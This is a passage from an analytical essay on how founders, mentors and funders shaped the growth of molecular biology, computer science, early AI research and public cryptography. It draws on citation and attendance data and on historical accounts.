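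Public fear of disease brought in more money. Phages are viruses, and Creager points out that the polio foundation and the American Cancer Society paid for much virus research before the federal government funded basic biomedical science on a large scale. Ellis had begun his phage project at Caltech to learn about viruses in cancer, and after the war the polio foundation supported Delbrück's laboratory there. An equally charming scientist who studied heredity in mosses would have had far less money to hire young physicists.

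The essay *Biophysics* describes physicists and physical chemists who were worn out by years of war work and looking for a new use for their talents when Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* appeared in 1944. The book suggested that studying heredity might reveal new laws of physics, and many founders of molecular biology said it had inspired them. According to Hayes, phage research drew about as many recruits from the physical sciences as from biology up to 1953.

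Schrödinger's influence came partly from Delbrück's work. *What Is Life?* rested on a model of the gene that Delbrück had published in 1935 with two colleagues in Berlin, in a journal so obscure that he said the paper got "a funeral first class". A physicist who read the book in 1945 and moved into biology had no tie to Delbrück, so a family tree would not record that Delbrück had helped to cause the move. But *Deep Reads*, a guide to books on the history of genetics, notes that *What Is Life?* never mentions phages. The book gave physicists a reason to take up biology, and some of them then chose to work on phages because of the summer course and Caltech.

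Other people entered the field after reading a paper. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York reported that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one bacterium to another. According to Wyatt's *When does Information become Knowledge?* (1972), it was generally accepted that molecular biology began with this paper. Joshua Lederberg, then a student at Columbia, wrote in his diary of the "excruciating pleasure of reading Avery". The Scientist's *'Unlimited in its Implications...'* reports that he soon persuaded his mentor, Francis Ryan, to let him begin research on bacterial genetics, for which he won a Nobel Prize in 1958.

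Britain and France had their own schools. In the 1930s William Astbury at Leeds used X-rays to work out the shapes of proteins and took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. In the late 1950s British researchers found the structures of two proteins, myoglobin and hemoglobin. The phage group influenced the French school but did not found it. Eugène and Élisabeth Wollman had studied phages at the Pasteur Institute in Paris before the war. Their son Élie later worked in Delbrück's laboratory, and many of the American group spent time at the Pasteur Institute. Its biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod went on to explain how cells switch genes on and off.

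Olby thinks modern molecular biology grew largely out of research on the implications of the double helix. On this view, the 1953 discovery itself drew many people into the field by giving them new problems to solve, such as how DNA encodes proteins. The phage group deserves some credit for the discovery, because Watson was a member and its experiments had helped show that phages carry their heredity in DNA. But Crick and the X-ray methods on which the discovery depended came from outside the group.

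### Who wrote the history

Much of the evidence about recruitment into the phage group comes from its own members. In 1966 John Cairns, Gunther Stent and James Watson edited *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a collection of autobiographical essays dedicated to Delbrück for his sixtieth birthday. Gerald Fling, of Caltech's biology division, reviewed it for Caltech's magazine, calling Delbrück "the central figure in the unfolding drama" and describing his laboratory as the place where new workers trained. Hayes's memoir draws repeatedly on the same essays for its stories of how people joined. Several sources can therefore agree about Delbrück's influence because they rely on the same book.

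The historian Pnina Abir-Am has criticized the group's account of its history since the 1990s. In a review of Neeraja Sankaran's *A Tale of Two Viruses*, a history of virus research, Abir-Am (2022) calls the 1966 volume a "winner take all" collection whose contributors made American phage research look as if it had started from scratch. Sankaran's book restores several predecessors to the history. Frank Macfarlane Burnet, working in London and Melbourne, and the Wollmans in Paris had correctly concluded before the war that phages have a hereditary continuity of their own. Max Schlesinger, a refugee in London, had pioneered the study of what phages are made of. Abir-Am asks why no one confronted the group's leaders about these omissions, since the leaders and the people they left out had trained in Europe and must have known each other.

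Given these predecessors, Luria's memory of being almost alone, which he recorded around the time the volume was in preparation, seems doubtful, or at least dependent on his qualification about molecular biology. Their fates also explain why the Americans had so few rivals after the war. Burnet had switched to immunology in the late 1930s, the Nazis deported the Wollmans to Auschwitz, where they died, and Schlesinger took his own life. If the Wollmans had survived, some of the young scientists who crossed the Atlantic to learn about phages might have learned in Paris. The American founders' net multiplier may have been large partly because the war had removed the alternatives.

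*The American Phage Group*, by the molecular biologist and historian William Summers, gives a fuller account. Summers drew on archives and on interviews he gathered over thirty years, and he stressed the variety of people involved and the role of chance. Arun (2024), in *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, praises him for including lesser-known members, women's place in the group and phage research in other countries. But Arun objects to the subtitle, which calls the group the founders of molecular biology, because the book itself shows that no single set of people founded the field. Interviews are also limited as evidence on recruitment, because people who took the course, lost interest and became chemists are much harder to find fifty years later than those who stayed.

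Summers also describes how the group narrowed the field. Some phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for generations while the bacterium copies them each time it divides, a state called lysogeny. According to Arun, Summers shows that the American group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their agenda. The seven phages of the treaty all kill the bacteria they infect, so researchers who kept to the treaty did not encounter lysogeny in their own experiments. André Lwoff took up the problem in Paris in about 1949 and solved it. The treaty made it easier to join phage research, but it also had a founder effect on the field's topics by steering newcomers away from one of its most important problems.

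### How much of a multiplier is left

The founders brought people into phage research who would probably not have come on their own. Weigle was running a physics institute in Geneva, and Doermann had trained on mold. The course is the best evidence because Hayes gives both the number of students and the number of successes. If at least 30 of the 130 students went on to work with phages or on bacterial genetics, that is at least 23 percent, or about three people per summer. This count includes any who would have entered the field anyway. The students had chosen to spend part of a summer on phages, and Hayes claims only that the course must at least have confirmed an interest they already had. If half of the 30 would have entered anyway, the ten courses added 15 people, and several instructors share the credit for them.

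Attendance at the Royaumont symposium gives a rough ceiling for the early years. If Delbrück, Luria and Hershey had recruited all of the fifty or so people there, directly or through others, their gross multiplier by 1952 would be about 16 each. The net figure must be lower, because the French had their own tradition and some of the physicists were looking for a way into biology anyway. That is still a large effect for three people over a decade.

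Nobody can calculate a multiplier for molecular biology as a whole from this history. By the 1960s the field included X-ray crystallographers, the Paris school and biochemists who had never taken the phage course. Its boundaries were also in dispute. A committee of the British Biochemical Society replied to a 1968 report on molecular biology by insisting that the subject was very much a part of biochemistry. Olby quotes a biochemist who called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence". If many of the new molecular biologists would otherwise have done similar work and called it biochemistry, part of the field's growth was a change of label.

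In the early 1950s Delbrück became interested in how organisms sense the world and began to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends toward light. He recruited for it much as he had for phage, with eight summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor from 1965 onward. They attracted more than 100 people, about as many per session as the first ten phage courses. Caltech's magazine reported that its phage group carried on under Robert Edgar, and in 1960 researchers there discovered a new class of mutations that gave the group a new direction. Phage research no longer needed Delbrück, but *Phycomyces* remained a small specialty even with his involvement. He was older by then, and the senses of a fungus may be a harder problem than the reproduction of a virus. Still, he used similar recruiting methods at the same laboratory for both subjects, and only phage research became the basis of a large field.

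## Computer science: recruits from within and from outside

Historians could follow the phage group through letters and memoirs because it was small. Computer science gained more than a million authors in fifty years, so studies of how they entered have to rely mostly on publication records. Computer science is also a whole discipline, with its own departments and degrees, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its many specialties.

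### Newcomers with and without a senior co-author

Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015), in *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, studied 1,327,115 computer science authors who published between 1960 and 2009, and their 2.6 million papers. Their model is a branching process, in which each member of a population has some number of offspring, who have offspring of their own. Galton and Watson first used this kind of model to study how family surnames die out. Wu and colleagues adapted it to research by adding immigrants, who arrive without a parent, and by letting parents keep having offspring for as long as they stay in the field.

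They had no complete record of who supervised whom, so they used co-authorship instead. Authors are newcomers in the year of their first paper. A newcomer who wrote a paper that year with someone who had published in an earlier year counts as offspring (an inside recruit). A newcomer who published alone, or only with other newcomers, counts as an immigrant (an outside entrant).

By this definition, outside entrants made up 91 percent of newcomers in 1960 and about 22 percent in 2009. Their number rose throughout the period, but the number of inside recruits rose much faster. The earliest growth therefore seems to have come mostly from outsiders, and later growth mostly from people whom existing members brought in. Wu and colleagues suggest that as the subject matured, outsiders found it harder to publish without an established partner.

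In every decade, about 53 percent of newcomers never published again after their first year. The rest had a 95 percent chance of remaining in each later year, however long they had been in the field, which gives an average of about twenty more years. Those who left probably included students who took other jobs and engineers or biologists who meant to write only one computing paper. A few may be duplicate records, because the researchers used the database's author records as they stood, and someone whose name appears in two forms can count as two people.

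These results allow a rough estimate of a gross multiplier, which, like R0 in the contagion models, includes people who would have come anyway. Wu and colleagues split the credit for each newcomer equally among the newcomer's first-year papers, and then among the senior co-authors of each paper. Authors who had entered in 1980 and were publishing in 2005 earned credit for an average of 0.56 newcomers that year. By then, about half of the authors still in the field published in any given year. At these rates, an author would earn credit for 5.7 newcomers over twenty years (20 × 0.51 × 0.56), of whom about 2.7 would publish beyond their first year. Before 1980, only about a fifth of authors published in a given year. At that publishing rate, the same author would earn credit for about one lasting recruit, so members would only have replaced themselves and the field would have needed outsiders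 to grow.

The fall from 91 to 22 percent probably exaggerates how much recruiting changed. Records from before 1960 were too incomplete to use, and computer science was only then becoming a separate subject. A newcomer in 1960 had hardly any earlier authors to write with, so the first figures were bound to be high.

Co-authorship also became more common, which reduces the share of apparent outsiders even if people enter the field the same way as before. In recent years, about 40 percent of each year's authors were newcomers. If newcomers chose their co-authors at random from that year's authors, 40 percent of those with one co-author would have no senior co-author. That share would fall to 16 percent for those with two co-authors and 6 percent for those with three.

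Mentors in earlier decades did not always co-author papers with their students, so authorship records can also miss them completely. George Forsythe, who founded Stanford's computer science department, supervised sixteen doctoral students who finished between 1960 and 1972. Donald Knuth's *George Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science* (1972) lists 83 articles by Forsythe, none co-authored with any of the sixteen. (One, Cleve Moler, wrote a book with him two years after finishing his doctorate.) The branching-process study would count a student of Forsythe's who first published alone as an outside entrant. It could also wrongly credit a senior co-author with recruiting a student who entered the field for other reasons.

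Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate bibliography of 838,000 authors and found similar trends. This makes it less likely that the results come from a fault in one database, but the problems of co-authorship affect both databases.

### The first departments

Stanford and Carnegie Mellon founded computer science departments in 1965, and MIT followed in 1968. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the number of departments offering doctorates in the United States and Canada rose from six in 1965 to 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995, an average growth of about 14 percent a year. Even 900 a year for fifty years would produce only 45,000 people, or 3.4 percent of the authors in the branching-process study. Most of the other authors trained in other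 subjects or other countries, or never finished a doctorate.

The first professors of computer science had to come from other fields, because nobody could yet take a degree in it. Forsythe was a numerical analyst, a mathematician who studies how to get accurate answers from step-by-step calculation. Stanford hired him as a professor of mathematics in 1957. He soon wanted colleagues in programming and AI, which mathematicians did not regard as mathematics, and in 1961 he set up a division of computer science inside the mathematics department. The division became a separate department in January 1965.

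Knuth went through Forsythe's letters and found that he wrote 195 in January and February 1964. Of these, 48 were attempts to recruit faculty, including two to Knuth himself. Forsythe's division then had three professors, two visiting assistant professors, an instructor and about forty master's students. Knuth suspected that Stanford had approached every computer scientist in America at least twice in the early 1960s.

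Much of this recruiting moved people between universities without adding anyone to the field. According to a blog post by the software company MathWorks, Forsythe's recruits included John McCarthy and Knuth. McCarthy had been leading AI research at MIT, which lost him to Stanford. It is less clear whether recruiting Knuth added someone to the field. As a graduate student in mathematics, he programmed as a hobby and had no idea that he would teach the subject. But he had already written two compilers, programs that translate other programs into a form a machine can run, and he began his long book on programming in 1962, years before he moved to Stanford.

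As in molecular biology, counting Forsythe's doctoral students as recruits to the new field may be partly a matter of labels. Of the sixteen, ten took their degrees in mathematics, four in computer science, and two in interdepartmental programs. Many of the ten would presumably have become numerical analysts anyway. Forsythe joked that numerical analysts had gone from being the odd people in mathematics departments to the odd people in computer science departments.

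Forsythe may have had a larger effect as an advocate. Knuth credits him, more than anyone else, with the rapid spread of computer science through the world's universities. Knuth also thought it inevitable that every university would eventually have a department, and said Forsythe's advocacy would make this happen sooner. He may have been generous, since Forsythe had hired him and had died suddenly only months before. But his account includes good evidence that the departments were coming anyway. In the 1950s IBM gave universities about a hundred computers on condition that they teach programming. Carnegie, Pennsylvania and Michigan had graduate programs under other names. In 1957, the year Forsythe arrived at Stanford, a consultant named Louis Fein urged the university to open a graduate school of computer science.

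Universities also imitated one another. Forsythe sent his dean copies of letters about the University of Wisconsin's "really major effort" in computer science, and other universities could point to Stanford. An early department could therefore help create others without sending them graduates. Neither a family tree nor a co-author count would record this influence.

If Forsythe mainly sped things up, his effect can be roughly estimated from the number of departments, which grew nearly linearly, by about five a year. If he put the whole country one year ahead, there would have been about five more departments at any given time than without him, until every university that wanted one had one. This is a large effect for one person, though much smaller than if he were credited with all 148 departments.

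### Who paid for the students

The United States government was funding computing long before these departments existed. The National Research Council estimates that it supplied about three quarters of the field's money before 1960, largely for military reasons. The System Development Corporation, a contractor that started out with the software for an air-defense network, had trained more than 10,000 employees in computer systems by 1963. About 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses, and the company's policy was not to stop them from leaving. Few of them became researchers, but they show how quickly a large military project could create a workforce in a subject that awarded 19 doctorates in 1966.

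The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the most important funder of university computing research. In 1962 it opened a computing office under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted computers to work interactively with people. The office had $15 million in 1965, far more than the other agencies that funded computing research. It didn't have to spread its money around the country, so it concentrated on a few strong places such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Its contracts ran for several years, so doctoral students could count on support until they finished, and it held conferences just for graduate students. Robert Taylor, who ran the office in the late 1960s, could not remember ever funding a researcher who worked alone.

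ARPA's funding made a few research groups large. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which later became the leading federal funder of basic research in computer science, supported individual researchers at a much wider range of universities. It also paid for campus computers and, from 1968, for new degree programs, which helped ordinary universities teach the subject.

The figures for student support come from a later period. From the mid-1970s to 1995, federal agencies paid for about 70 percent of university research in computer science. Between 1985 and 1996, the share of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering with federal support rose from 14 to 20 percent nationally. At MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, the share was about 56 percent. The national figure probably understates support for future researchers, because it includes master's students. At Stanford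 in 1997, 27 percent of graduate students in these subjects had federal support, but an estimated 50 to 60 percent of doctoral students did.

A professor with a federal contract could therefore take on students whom an equally persuasive professor without one would have had to turn away. A family tree shows all these students as the professor's recruits. Without the contract, some would have found the money elsewhere or entered another branch of engineering, so the government's net multiplier is as hard to establish as the professor's.

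American universities awarded 89 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1966 and 42,000 in 1986, but only 25,000 in 1995. The National Research Council attributes the fall to the job market, students' changing preferences and attempts by crowded departments to send students elsewhere. Federal money for university research in computer science grew over the same years, and so did the number of doctorates. Foreign students contributed to the growth in doctorates, as their share rose from 20 percent in the early 1970s to 40 percent in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of them had first trained abroad, so their interest in computing probably did not begin with an American professor.

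### The founders of artificial intelligence

AI had a few well-known founders, whose influence lasted for decades. In the summer of 1956, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and several others met at Dartmouth College for a research project on what McCarthy had named artificial intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had also supported Delbrück and Luria, gave $7,500 for the project. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, also took part. Minsky then built up AI research at MIT, McCarthy did the same at Stanford, and Newell and Simon led it at Carnegie Mellon.

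Fleck's sociological study *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982) described how such pioneers became the field's establishment, and traced the history of AI laboratories and their government support in the United States and Britain. McCarthy reviewed *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book that contains a version of the study. He agreed that the American pioneers had met early, formed lasting research groups and become the authorities in the field, but wrote that "it's hard to see how it could have been otherwise." He also complained that the history left out people whose ideas failed and who dropped out.

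This is a serious objection to treating the founders' later prominence as evidence of a large multiplier. Some of the first people in any successful field will eventually lead it, whether or not they caused its success. Their students will also be prominent at first, because there are few other places to train. A fair test would include early researchers who had students and money but left no school, much as a fair test of Mullins's stages would include groups that failed.

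The Dartmouth meeting probably recruited few people. McCarthy objected to Fleck's description of it as a summer school, because the participants were not divided into lecturers and students. Newell and Simon had started in the field about two years earlier, and Arthur Samuel and Alex Bernstein had also written programs before the meeting. The founders brought in far more people afterwards, through their laboratories. Minsky's student Patrick Winston, for example, took over the MIT laboratory in 1972 and ran it for 25 years.

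These laboratories were at the universities where ARPA concentrated its money. In 1963 ARPA began to fund Project MAC, a large MIT program on computers that many people could use at once. The project received $25 million by 1970, and $1 million went to MIT's AI laboratory. The founders' students therefore had some of the field's best teachers and best funding, and their careers alone cannot show which mattered more.

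The students who left had the same mentors as those who stayed, but often lacked the money to continue the research and train students of their own. According to the National Research Council, ARPA trained generations of young researchers but did little to help them continue the same work at other universities. Many had to apply what they had learned elsewhere, which quickly spread ARPA's methods into civilian uses. Mentorship without funding therefore seems to have been better at spreading techniques than at creating new research groups. The comparison with the students who stayed is imperfect, because the laboratories may have kept their strongest graduates.

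McCarthy wrote that European AI research long lived on "crumbs left by the more established sciences". New PhDs there could not start AI projects, so laboratory heads were often older people with reputations in other fields. In Britain, a critical report by the physicist James Lighthill then set off one of several periods of scarce funding. McCarthy thought AI would also have developed much more slowly in the United States if its pioneers had had to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers to pay for it. He attributed their good fortune to Licklider and to timing, since ARPA had new money just when they were ready to ask for it. McCarthy received some of that money, but his account carries some weight because he gave away credit he could have claimed for himself and his colleagues.

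McCarthy recalled that Licklider complained in about 1960 that the military was building huge command systems without supporting the relevant science, and that ARPA offered him a budget and an office to run. The National Research Council's history gives other causes as well, including President Kennedy's call for better command systems and the ambitions of ARPA's director, Jack Ruina. Licklider, a psychologist who trained none of the founders' students, may have done as much to enlarge the field as any of the founders. He also had a lasting effect on what ARPA funded. He chose Ivan Sutherland to succeed him, and Sutherland's successor, Taylor, said that he had wholeheartedly adopted Licklider's vision of interactive computing.

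But the money depended partly on the founders. Licklider chose MIT for Project MAC because of the variety of computing research there, which included Minsky's work on AI. If Minsky had worked somewhere else, some of the money might have gone there. As with Watson's fellowship, both the scientist and the funder may have been necessary.

The founders' effect on the make-up of the field is easier to see. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid any association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback led by Norbert Wiener. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon came to treat machine intelligence mainly as a matter of writing programs, which Wiener and other prominent thinkers of the time did not see as the key. Alan Turing had made the same case for programming in 1950, but when McCarthy asked a panel in about 1979 who had read Turing's paper early in their AI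 work, nobody had. So the approach seems to have spread through the founders and their laboratories. If ARPA had given the same money to Wiener's followers, it might have produced just as many researchers working on quite different things.

In *The Current State Of AI*, Schank complained that laboratories had tended to keep their own best students and had become inbred. Their theories often had little to do with one another, he wrote, and they had even developed separate ideas about which topics mattered. Schank led a rival group at Yale, and his description leaves out some important exchanges between laboratories. Edward Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student at Carnegie, became a leader of AI research at Stanford, and Raj Reddy, who had been McCarthy's student at Stanford, became one at Carnegie Mellon, though both ended up at universities that ARPA favored.

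## Cryptography in secret and in public

AI's early history happened only once, so nobody can know what its founders' ideas would have led to in other circumstances. The history of cryptography, the study of how to keep messages and data secure, comes closer to an experiment. Two groups found the field's most important modern ideas within a few years of each other. One worked for British intelligence and kept the ideas secret, and the other published them.

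### The same discovery in two places

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, because the same key encrypted and decrypted a message. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but have great difficulty recovering them from the product.

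A related method, key exchange, lets two strangers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. In a toy version, Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3 and announces 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16 and announces the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their shared secret. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who hears only the announcements has great difficulty working out the secret.

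In 1970, James Ellis of the British agency GCHQ wrote two papers on the possibility of "non-secret" encryption, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson worked out key exchange soon afterwards. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reports that Ellis was inspired by an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories during the Second World War, who had realized that the recipient of a signal could add noise to the line to drown out the signal for everyone else. GCHQ disclosed the work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died.

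By then the ideas had been public for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published theirs in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA the next year. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had started working on the same problem in 1974. He later became Hellman's doctoral student, so an academic family tree would list him as Hellman's recruit even though he had found the subject by himself. Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

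GCHQ produced six papers on the subject between 1970 and 1987. An O'Reilly textbook describes the 1987 paper as Ellis's review of the agency's earlier work. The American papers, by contrast, led to a field with its own association, conferences and journal.

The contrast is good evidence that a discovery does not draw people into a public field if nobody outside hears of it. But secrecy also kept Ellis and his colleagues from training outside students, speaking at open conferences or selling a product, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. Their section's main job was to provide secure codes for the government and armed forces, so it had little reason to look for other users. They were also early, since the cheap digital hardware, cash dispensers and computer networks that Diffie and Hellman wrote about were all much less common in 1970.

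Money probably explains less of the difference, because governments paid for work on both sides. The US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly funded the research that led to RSA, according to an official history quoted in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) by Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis. Secrecy did not keep cryptography small either. Rogaway puts the US government's cryptologic program at about 35,000 employees in the early 2010s, though many of them were surely not researchers. Secret agencies recruit too, but outsiders cannot count how many people at GCHQ took up Ellis's idea.

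The GCHQ story also reduces the credit due to the people who published. Ellis, Merkle, and Diffie and Hellman all reached the central idea within about six years of each other, although a nomination quoted in the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie with creating "an entire new field of scientific inquiry". If Diffie and Hellman had worked on something else, Merkle or another outsider would probably have started the public field a little later.

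### An open field under pressure

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, would have preferred no public research in cryptography. Its official internal history, which it later declassified, treats the funding of RSA as a mistake. NSA reviewers had seen Rivest's proposal beforehand and raised no objection, because it was too vague for them to recognize the danger. The NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, then visited the Navy's research office to make sure it would consult the agency about such grants in future. In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that its meetings and journals might be breaking arms-export law.

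The pressure may have put off some researchers and attracted others. The mathematician Neal Koblitz, whom Rogaway cites, regards the first CRYPTO conference in 1981 as an act of defiance. Diffie testified that he had worked on cryptography because he worried about privacy in a world where people would have close relationships with others they had never met. The interference continued for a long time but did not stop the field. Rogaway writes that in 1996 the NSA tried to block an NSF grant to him, but the program manager refused to block it and told him about the attempt.

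About 100 people came to the first CRYPTO, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to UCSB. They slept in the university's dormitories and talked in the lounges, which gave the field the kind of meeting place that, in Frickel and Gross's theory, helps a new movement succeed. Companies were already interested in the subject. IACR's *List of Publications* includes talks from that meeting on electronic cards, a system for managing RSA keys, and the products, costs and trends of the market at the time.

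On the last day of the 1982 meeting, its organizer, David Chaum, gathered some of those present to start the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). According to a report by the historian David Kahn, reproduced in *Accounts of IACR Formation*, so many conferences had taken place within a short time that people wanted someone to coordinate them. The association therefore organized a field that was already growing, and its first members had entered that field before the association existed. It may still have helped the field grow faster.

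According to UCSB, attendance at CRYPTO peaked at 500 around 2000 and later settled at 300 to 400. The IACR reported 353 attendees for 2009 (Preneel 2010, *IACR Membership Meeting Crypto 2010*) and 412 for 2011 (IACR 2012, slides). By then it also ran two other general conferences, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt, and four specialist ones. Total attendance at all seven was 1,810 in 2009 and 1,647 in 2011, with some people counted more than once. Membership figures add little because conference attendees automatically become members unless they opt out.

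Attendance at CRYPTO grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1981 to 2011. This probably understates the field's growth, because specialist meetings drew people who might otherwise have gone to CRYPTO. Comparing the 100 people at CRYPTO in 1981 with attendance at all seven conferences in 2011 gives a rate of 9.8 percent a year. That is probably too high, because it counts some people twice in 2011 and leaves out those who went only to other meetings in 1981. Even the higher rate is less than half of the 21 percent a year estimated for AI safety.

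If a field grows 10 percent a year, starting two years late makes it about 17 percent smaller at any later date. If someone else would have published two years after Diffie and Hellman, that is a rough estimate of how much they added to the size of cryptography. In 2011 it amounted to a few hundred extra attendances, which is still a large effect for two people.

The peak around 2000 shows how much outside demand mattered. UCSB dates it to the height of public attention to computer security, when banks and shops were moving onto the internet and needed encryption. Attendance then fell, although the founders had more academic descendants than ever. If recruiting by members had been the main influence, attendance should have kept rising. But CRYPTO set an attendance record in 2018, according to IACR minutes, and in 2025 it received and accepted more papers than ever before. Abdalla (2025),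 the IACR's president, put submissions to its three general conferences at more than 1,500 a year.

### From Blum to provable security

The best-known mentorship chain in the open field starts with Manuel Blum, a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley. He supervised Adleman, and later Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who wrote *Probabilistic Encryption* in 1982 as graduate students.

Their paper dealt with a weakness of the first public-key systems. If a committee member encrypts a vote, "yes" or "no", with the chair's public key, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the same key and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali added randomness to the encryption, so that the same word looks different each time. They also defined secure encryption. Roughly, seeing the encrypted message should give someone almost no help in working out anything about its contents.

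This led to a general method called provable security, which Rogaway (2016) describes in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*. Researchers first specify what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. They then design a system that depends on a simpler tool, and prove that anyone who could break the system could also break the tool. The proof shows that the system is safe from the specified attacks if the tool is safe, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe.

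Goldwasser and Micali moved to MIT, where Goldwasser supervised Joe Kilian, and Micali supervised Mihir Bellare and Rogaway. Rogaway remembers the MIT of the 1980s as a place where beauty and philosophical interest counted for more than usefulness; one paper was titled "How to Play ANY Mental Game". Rogaway and Bellare then went to IBM, where people asked them about Kerberos, a system for checking computer users' identities. Kerberos came from MIT, but no MIT cryptographer had worked on it, and Rogaway had never heard of it. When he read up on the subject, he was shocked to find a "shadow" community of academics who studied such systems with tools from logic and algebra. Their work rarely appeared at the main cryptography conferences, and most of them did not call themselves cryptographers.

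Bellare and Rogaway adapted their teachers' method to practical problems. Earlier proofs mostly described what happens as keys grow longer without limit, which does little to help an engineer whose key has a fixed length. With Kilian, they analyzed a standard way of computing the short tag that shows a message is genuine. According to Rogaway, if a forger has seen the tags of a billion one-kilobyte messages, computed with the widely used AES cipher, the forger's chance of success is at most 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion, above the chance of breaking AES itself.

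The practical version of provable security took years to catch on, because the problems didn't interest theorists and the proofs didn't interest engineers. Bellare recalled in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that only a few years earlier, hardly anyone but theoreticians had known of provable security. By 2016, Rogaway estimated that roughly half of academic work in cryptography followed the approach.

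As with Dyson and Feynman's diagrams, the chain's influence on how people work is much easier to see than its influence on how many people work in the field. Blum deserves only part of the credit even for the first. Oded Goldreich, who did as much as almost anyone to develop the theory, earned his doctorate in Israel under a different supervisor. Andrew Yao published his own definition of secure encryption in 1982. Diffie and Hellman had already written in 1976 that computer science might produce provably secure systems and turn an "ancient art into a science". Formal proofs would probably have reached cryptography without Blum's students, though perhaps later and in another style.

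Cryptographers disagree about how different the field's style could have been. Rogaway argues that cryptography is "socially constructed", meaning that the habits and tastes of its practitioners shaped it. He contrasts this with the view in Goldreich's essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, which defends the theoretical approach against two critics. Rogaway reads the essay as treating cryptography as a science that gets closer to the truth over time. If that is right, other founders would have arrived at much the same definitions. The shadow community is evidence for Rogaway's view, since capable people with similar problems chose different tools. But researchers later used his and Bellare's model to analyze Kerberos and the protocol that secures websites, as one would expect if good definitions are eventually adopted wherever they come from.

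### Rogaway's complaint about politics

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how much of the world's communication the agency and its partners were collecting. Rogaway was struck that most of his colleagues did not think this had anything to do with them. In a lecture to the IACR in December 2015, published as *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, he called the field's failure to resist mass surveillance a failure of its culture. He argued that Diffie, Hellman and Chaum had all been open about their social and political concerns, but that the academics who followed them had turned cryptography into a set of puzzles.

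Rogaway's main evidence is a comparison of Goldwasser and Micali's paper with a 1981 paper by Chaum, which proposed hiding who emails whom by passing messages through a series of computers that each remove a layer of encryption and shuffle the order. By October 2015, the two papers had 3,818 and 4,481 citations respectively. Rogaway looked up the ten most cited papers that cite each of them and found that the two groups had no conference or journal in common. The papers citing Goldwasser and Micali appeared mainly at the leading conferences on cryptography and theory, while those citing Chaum appeared in places Rogaway had mostly never heard of.

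Rogaway rejects the explanation that Chaum's problem was just harder to treat with mathematical precision. Researchers did formally define security for Chaum's scheme, though only in 2003. They had also quickly welcomed multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result without revealing their own data, even though it is harder to define and the first papers lacked definitions and proofs. Rogaway found a clearer difference in how the papers begin, with a scientific question if they build on Goldwasser and Micali and a social need if they build on Chaum.

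The comparison shows that the two lines of work separated, but it is weaker evidence about why. Citations trace ideas, not who trained whom. Twenty papers are a small sample, and the most cited papers on Chaum's side may come from computer networking simply because more people work in that field. The students who chose MIT's theory group may also have preferred puzzles to politics before they arrived.

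Chaum started the association whose conferences later neglected his subject, so founding it did not give him lasting control over its topics. Goldwasser and Micali trained students who later wrote and reviewed papers for those conferences, whereas Chaum left academia around 1990 to run an electronic-cash company. This fits the idea that founders influence a field more by training students than by organizing, but one case can't establish it.

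Rogaway also blames funding. He argues that sponsors' aims influence what researchers work on, and that neither governments nor most companies want much progress on privacy. Among CRYPTO papers from 2000 to 2010 that acknowledged outside American funding, fewer than 15 percent named the Defense Department. The share rose to 25 percent in 2011 and 65 percent in 2012–2015. Chaum's line of work had split off long before this rise, so the rise cannot have caused the split, though it may help to maintain it. An NSA employee who attended Eurocrypt in 1992 saw little to fear, reporting, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

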